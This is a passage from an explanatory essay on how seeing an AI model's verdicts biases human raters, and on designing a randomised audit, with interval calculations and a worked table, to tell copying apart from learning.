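*Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* describes a test of what radiologists remember at least a day after seeing chest X-rays. The 33 readers said they remembered 50% of the X-rays they had seen before, but also 20% of those they had not. They correctly gave the patient's code name or the image's place in the sequence for only five of 396 images. Half of those images were new, and readers had little reason to learn such details, so the result doesn't show how well they would remember whether a diagnosis came from an AI.

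A washout period makes sense if a rater has to judge the same pair of answers twice, because the aim is for the rater to forget the first verdict. It may backfire if the rater has to write something original and leave out the model's ideas. To reject an idea as the model's, the rater has to remember where it came from, and people can forget that while the idea itself still comes to mind.

The best evidence for this comes from Hollins and colleagues. Their participants thought of fewer of their partner's ideas after a week than after a day, but claimed more of them as their own.

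After a long enough break, a rater should forget the content too, but nobody knows how long that takes. An AI's arguments about psychology still affected people's beliefs two months later, so the four-week break used in radiology is unlikely to erase a standard that a rater has accepted.

### A randomised audit

A developer can measure how much exposure changes its own raters' labels, and whether a remedy helps:

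1. People who have not seen the model's output establish the right answers to a set of test items.
2. The developer randomly assigns raters to work with or without the model's verdicts, and decides in advance how to analyse the results.
3. Both groups judge the same items, and the developer compares how often each agrees with the model.
4. A week later, both groups judge new items without any verdicts. Any difference in agreement that remains is carry-over.
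5. Raters then say where they got the ideas and standards they used, and the developer checks their answers against the log.

In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader judged half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves a month later. This removes differences between people from the comparison. But readers who have learned something from the AI can apply it to the cases they judge alone, which would make the effect of exposure look smaller. The developer avoids this problem by assigning each rater to only one condition.

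Suppose each group makes 400 judgements, and the exposed raters agree with the model on 68.5% of them while the others agree on 55%, as in the earlier invented example. The gap is 13.5 points, and its 95% interval is:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates of agreement, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of judgements. The interval runs from about 7 to 20 points.

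That calculation treats all 800 judgements as independent, although some raters follow an AI much more than others. The FDA recommends intervals that allow for differences between readers and between cases. If each rater makes *m* judgements and the correlation between a rater's judgements is *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens to about 4 to 23 points. Recruiting more raters narrows the interval more than giving the same raters more items.

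### Why the audit needs items the model gets wrong

Raters may agree with a model more often because they copy it or because they learn from it, and the overall gap in agreement doesn't show which. In the invented example, the model is right on 60% of items and an unexposed rater on 75%. The table compares that rater with one who adopts the model's answer on a random 30% of items, and with one who adopts only the model's right answers.

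| | Unexposed | Adopts answers at random | Adopts only right answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement on all items | 55% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Agreement where the model is right | 75% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Agreement where the model is wrong | 25% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Rater's accuracy | 75% | 70.5% | 88.5% |

Both exposed raters show the same 13.5-point gap, but exposure made the first less accurate and the second much more accurate. On the items the model gets wrong, the first agrees with the model 22.5 points more often than the unexposed rater does, while the second agrees with it no more often than the unexposed rater does.

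With 400 judgements per group, 160 would be on items the model gets wrong, and the 95% interval for the 22.5-point gap would run from about 12 to 33 points. If the model got only 10% of items wrong, each group would have just 40 such judgements, and the interval would widen to about 2 to 43 points. To audit an accurate model, a developer therefore has to add items the model is known to get wrong.

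*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test that included ten cases with false alarms from the AI. The nine readers did not know the mix of cases. The FDA warns that adding unusual cases can change how readers perform, and raters who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than in ordinary work. Spreading the added items over several weeks should reduce this problem.

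To test a warning, the developer would add a third group that sees both the warning and the verdicts. The developer would also need items the model gets right, because a warning that made raters reject every verdict would look like a success on the items it gets wrong. If the warning reduced agreement with wrong verdicts from 47.5% to 37.5%, the audit would need about 380 independent judgements of wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. A small pilot that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence that a warning doesn't work.
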